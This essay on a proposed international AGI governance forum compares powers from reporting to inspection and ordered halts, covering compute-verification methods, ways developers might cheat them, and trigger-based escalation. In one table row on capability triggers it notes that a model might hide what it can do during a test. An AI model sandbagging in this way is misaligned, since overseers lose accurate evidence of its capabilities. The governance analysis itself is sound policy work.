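A 72-hour rule may be too slow for military accidents. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes an unofficial dialogue whose members worry about an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network or launching a military cyber operation. The US or Chinese government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. China Central Television recounts a milder case, reported by CNN in September, in which an American analyst's chatbot wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. Forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer checked the report.

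Armed forces should handle such emergencies through their own line, staffed at all hours. They would speak more frankly there than in a forum with dozens of members and company advisers. Autonomous weapons can stay with the experts in Geneva, who are already assigned to write an instrument on them. Moving the subject to the AGI forum would also bring Russia's objections there.

Training is different, because a model can be just as dangerous whether a ministry or a company pays for it. If the forum exempted military laboratories, a developer could avoid every threshold by moving its largest training run to a defence contract. Armed forces would resist opening such projects to outsiders, so the forum would probably have to start by asking governments only to confirm that they apply the same tests to military models as to commercial ones.

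## What powers an AGI forum would hold

A forum can discuss incident notices or training limits without any formal powers. It would need some powers to check whether members reported honestly, and more to stop a developer who ignored a limit. Researchers have proposed bodies with powers ranging from writing reports to halting a training run.

### Eight possible powers

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) compares eight functions and shows that the powers a body needs depend on its purpose. A body meant to spread the benefits of AI would need to build agreement among experts and give countries access to models. A body meant to restrain rival states would need to monitor compliance and control inputs such as chips. In 2023 several organisations were already discussing AI's risks or writing voluntary standards, but hardly anyone was overseeing compliance.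 Some of the paper's writers worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which such a body would have to oversee.

Other proposals concentrate on particular powers. Jerome Glenn's list in his Club of Rome article runs from an observatory to a possible UN agency. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying national regulators. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agency that could eventually inspect data centres. The most drastic proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that sees superintelligence built with current methods as a threat to human survival. The draft appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

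| Power | Closest existing body | AI proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Convene and report | UN Global Dialogue | UN General Assembly session on AGI |
| Assess the science | UN climate panel | Glenn's observatory; a Commission on Frontier AI, from Ho and colleagues |
| Receive notifications | UN registry of space launches | Advance notice of large training runs, from Scher and colleagues |
| Set standards | International Civil Aviation Organization | An Advanced AI Governance Organization, from Ho and colleagues |
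| Certify national regulators | Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' controls on money laundering | An International AI Organization, from Trager and colleagues |
| Inspect | IAEA | An International AI Agency, from *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* |
| Order a halt | UN Security Council | A Coalition Technical Body, from Scher and colleagues |
| Run development itself | CERN, the European physics laboratory | A Frontier AI Collaborative, from Ho and colleagues |

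The table lists the powers roughly in order of how much a government would have to give up, starting with the least, but a forum could acquire them in a different order. For example, a joint laboratory could open without inspectors and would need them only if its members also promised to stop developing AI elsewhere.

### Certifying regulators

Trager and colleagues would have each government regulate its own companies. An international organisation would certify countries whose rules and enforcement met a common minimum. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified ones, and could refuse to sell them chips. To be certified, a country might also have to write these restrictions into its own law, so it would risk losing its certificate if it kept trading with a violator.

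This plan would mostly keep foreign inspectors out of company laboratories, which should make it easier for the United States and China to accept. Aviation works similarly, since governments can close their airspace to flights from countries that do not meet international standards.

However, a product made with AI is harder to stop at a border than an aircraft, because a customs officer cannot tell whether an uncertified model helped to design, say, a car. The threat of lost trade would also work better on a small exporter than on the United States or China, whose markets the other members would not want to lose. The plan leaves out military AI, so a government could avoid the rules by moving a project into a military program.

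### Ordering a halt

The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the bill before the US Congress. This limit is low enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, which took about four times as many operations to train. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site. A technical body could pause any approved run that produced worrying results.

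Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. Governments would ban research that makes powerful AI easier to build. If sanctions and diplomacy failed to stop a forbidden project, members could sabotage or bomb it, and the other members would agree not to treat this as aggression.

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a moratorium and borrowed from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Neither treaty authorises its members to bomb a violator. Scher and colleagues argue that states have always claimed a right to defend themselves, and that written conditions might restrain them. They cite the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran had not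 consented in advance, whereas members of their treaty would have to.

### What inspectors would check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers locating AI hardware, checking that known hardware is not being used for a forbidden training run, and confirming that model test results are authentic.

Inspectors would locate hardware by comparing owners' declarations with the sales records of chip makers and server companies. Satellites would help find the largest sites, which need substations and give off a lot of heat. At 700 watts each, 100,000 H100 chips draw 70 megawatts before cooling. Inspectors could visit any building with unexplained power use, including aluminium smelters, in case a government had secretly filled one with chips. Smuggled hardware would still be missing from the records, and Scher and colleagues think 100,000 to a million H100s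 have probably been smuggled into China.

Finding a data centre does not show what its chips are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe one way to check:

1. The developer declares what it ran, and keeps the model, code and data available for confidential checks.
2. Power meters and other sensors measure the site's activity, from which inspectors estimate how much computing took place.
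3. A small cluster of computers that both sides trust repeats parts of the declared work, to see whether it gives the same results.
4. Inspectors add up the declared work and compare it with their estimate. A large remainder suggests a hidden training run.

A developer could cheat by understating how efficiently its declared work ran and using the spare computing power for something else. To catch this, inspectors would need reliable estimates of how efficiently a given job can run, which nobody has yet developed.

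### Which methods are ready

Baker and colleagues assess six methods for monitoring projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Their July 2025 RAND working paper, which had not gone through formal peer review, draws on 18 expert interviews.

| Method | Readiness in July 2025 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Some exist, but not for this purpose | A chip's supplier could build in a secret flaw |
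| Devices that read data passing between chips | Need development | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Need development | Developers could fake the declared work |
| Protection and rewards for whistleblowers | Ready | A secret project may employ few people, all loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | People can lie |
| National intelligence | Already in use | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

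Verification methods that depend on people are ready, but those that depend on equipment probably won't withstand a determined government until engineers have built and attacked several versions. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but plausible designs still need testing. If all the methods worked, they would reinforce each other, because a government that cheated would have to defeat the sensors and keep the staff quiet.

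A forum could begin by testing the equipment at a few sites, much as chemical companies once rehearsed inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recommends trial audits that cover only the largest clusters and are designed to protect trade secrets.

### Better algorithms and smaller clusters

A limit measured in computing operations weakens as programmers find more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to perform 10²⁴ operations, and how long they would take to train an equally capable model after four years of progress at that rate. The times assume that the chips run at full speed, which real chips do not.

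| H100 chips | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time for an equal model four years later | Would satellites help find them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 2 minutes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 21 minutes | Yes |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.5 hours | Somewhat |
| 100 | 117 days | 35 hours | No |
| 16 | 2 years | 9 days | No |

Today a cluster small enough to escape monitoring under the draft treaty would need two years to exceed the treaty's limit. Four years from now, as training methods improve, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in just over a week. Soon after that, training such a model would take fewer than 10²² operations, so nobody would have to report it. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, saved about as much computing as two ordinary years of progress.

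The draft treaty also restricts research, which its drafters acknowledge is normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough that interviews and whistleblowers could help detect violations. Research would still be harder to monitor than chips, which inspectors can count, because an idea can spread in one conversation.

A milder solution is to keep lowering the limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that experts revise it whenever a model reaches a given score with less computing than before. This would keep the rule up to date, but each revision would bring more and smaller clusters under inspection. Scher and colleagues warn that home computers could eventually become powerful enough to matter, but oppose monitoring them.

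### Commercial secrecy

The draft treaty would require developers to show the technical body all the code and data for a monitored run. Inspectors could not take storage devices away, but the body would share information about declared runs with the American and Chinese governments. Companies would object with good reason, because a few lines of code may be their most valuable secret. But those runs could use only methods on an approved list, so the code might contain fewer secrets than it does now.

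Baker and colleagues would instead have machines analyse the sensitive material and tell inspectors only whether it complied. If this worked, each side could detect cheating without learning much else. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests rivals need that combination. But the American and Chinese governments would first have to trust the machines, and each would worry about sensors made by the other in its own data centres.

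Even perfect verification could confirm only that developers had followed the rule. A model trained within the limit might still be dangerous.

### Who would decide

Under a consensus rule, much depends on what happens when members disagree. The draft treaty would initially give the only two council seats to the United States and China, each with a veto over any decision. A monitored training run would need approval from both, so disagreement would prevent it from starting. The head of the technical body could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the old limits would return after 30 days unless both governments accepted the change, so disagreement in that case would favour the developers.

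Both arrangements have drawbacks. The Chinese and American inspectors could each refuse to approve the other country's training runs just to help their own country's companies. A one-month emergency limit may expire before investigators can work out what happened.

If an AGI forum made decisions by a qualified majority, such as two-thirds, no single member could block them. Wasil and colleagues note that the IAEA's Board needs two-thirds of its members to choose a Director General. They also describe accusations that Russia has blocked updates to the export lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates sales of arms and dual-use goods by consensus. One member could likewise block updates to an AGI forum's technical limits if they required consensus, and those limits would go out of date faster than Wassenaar's lists.

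The two leading powers are very unlikely to let other countries outvote them on whether their own companies can train a model. A forum could let a majority update technical definitions and order inspections, but require both powers to agree to any new limit. For inspections, it could also copy the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless a three-quarters vote stops it.

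### Starting weak and adding powers

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept their treaty now. They sketch a path that starts with declarations and information-sharing, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. The United States and China would then notify each other of large training runs, test inspection methods together, and finally negotiate the ban. Each step depends on growing political will, so governments could stay at the first step indefinitely.

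A forum could instead agree beforehand on events that would give it more power, as in this example.

| Trigger | New power | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Two years after the founding | Advance notice of large training runs | Members postpone the date |
| A model completes long research projects without help | Trial inspections of the largest data centres | The developer delays the test, or the model hides what it can do |
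| One system causes serious incidents in two countries | A 30-day pause for similar systems | Members dispute the cause |
| Trial inspections catch deliberate practice violations | Binding limits on training | Cheaper training has made the limits useless |

Governments could write all these powers into the founding treaty, so that each could take effect later without another vote. But the US Senate would have to approve the strongest power at the start, when it seemed least necessary. Glenn's framework convention would let governments add rules later through separate protocols. More countries would probably join such a convention, but each could reject the protocol that mattered most.

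The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a procedure for restoring UN sanctions that was designed to get around the Security Council veto. Any country in the deal could report a serious breach, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and under its terms the sanctions returned the following month. The procedure worked as its drafters intended, but it could not make Russia and China cooperate, and both refused to recognise the sanctions.

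The pressure to ignore a trigger would probably be greater with AGI. A government would have to accept new limits just as one of its companies was close to building a model that could give it a lasting advantage. The company would also hold most of the evidence about whether the trigger had been reached, and could question the test.

A trigger can also come too late. Once someone has trained a model that can do great harm or automate AI research, limiting training is not enough, because anyone with a copy can run the model. Scher and colleagues accept that controlling the use of existing models would require far more intrusive measures. They designed their treaty to take effect before anyone builds AGI that could automate AI research. If Jensen Huang is right that AGI has arrived, the treaty may already need those measures.

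### Objections to a forum

Some critics fear that a body without powers would reassure people who should be worried. A government could point to its seat on the forum when voters demanded domestic rules, much as the Soviet Union submitted yearly biological reports while making biological weapons. Supporters can reply that the IAEA's early safeguards were also limited, and that negotiators find it easier to strengthen an organisation than to create one in a crisis. Each side's example supports its point, but the forum could reduce the risk of false reassurance by publishing a yearly list of the developers it could not examine and the members that had not reported.

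A strong body could entrench the countries already ahead. Under the draft treaty, the two council members could amend the text without a vote from the other members. A country that left would have to give up its large AI clusters and would still face attack if others suspected it of building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues reply that the council could add members, and that the alternative is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. That comparison will persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon, but those who doubt it will see the treaty only as giving two governments permanent control over everyone else's computers.

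Officials could also abuse these powers. A government could use the monitoring of researchers to harass critics, or call an attack on a rival's data centre self-defence. The draft treaty's council would review each attack, but it needs consensus to act, so an attacker with a seat could presumably block any finding against itself. Baker and colleagues recommend monitoring only very large projects and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Those safeguards would help but would also make a quick response harder.

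Talks might also slow careful developers without restraining reckless ones. Scher and colleagues partly agree. They expect that a Chinese company would soon catch up if the United States paused alone, and that someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years if the two countries paused together. They conclude that a halt must cover every country. The objection is weaker against incident notices and shared tests, which take developers little time. But it does mean that governments should have working verification before they ask anyone to limit training.

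Verification can break down for reasons that have nothing to do with the technology. Russia stopped American inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals, in August 2022, and suspended its participation six months later because of Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the numerical limits, but neither could properly check the other. A dispute over Taiwan could similarly disrupt inspections of AI.

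### What Washington and Beijing would accept

The two governments could also refuse. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt, and neither appears to have publicly offered a binding international limit on training since.

The American government rejects global governance, which leaves little room for such a limit, although President Trump's undefined "joint guardrails" could in principle include one. China's government wants the UN to have the central role, but it has dismissed American companies' calls for a slowdown and has not said whether a UN body could inspect Chinese data centres.

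Given these positions, a forum that included both countries could hold meetings, assess the science and receive notifications. It might also compare testing methods. The United States would object to certification because it opposes global governance, and inspection would require each government to let in inspectors it suspects of spying.
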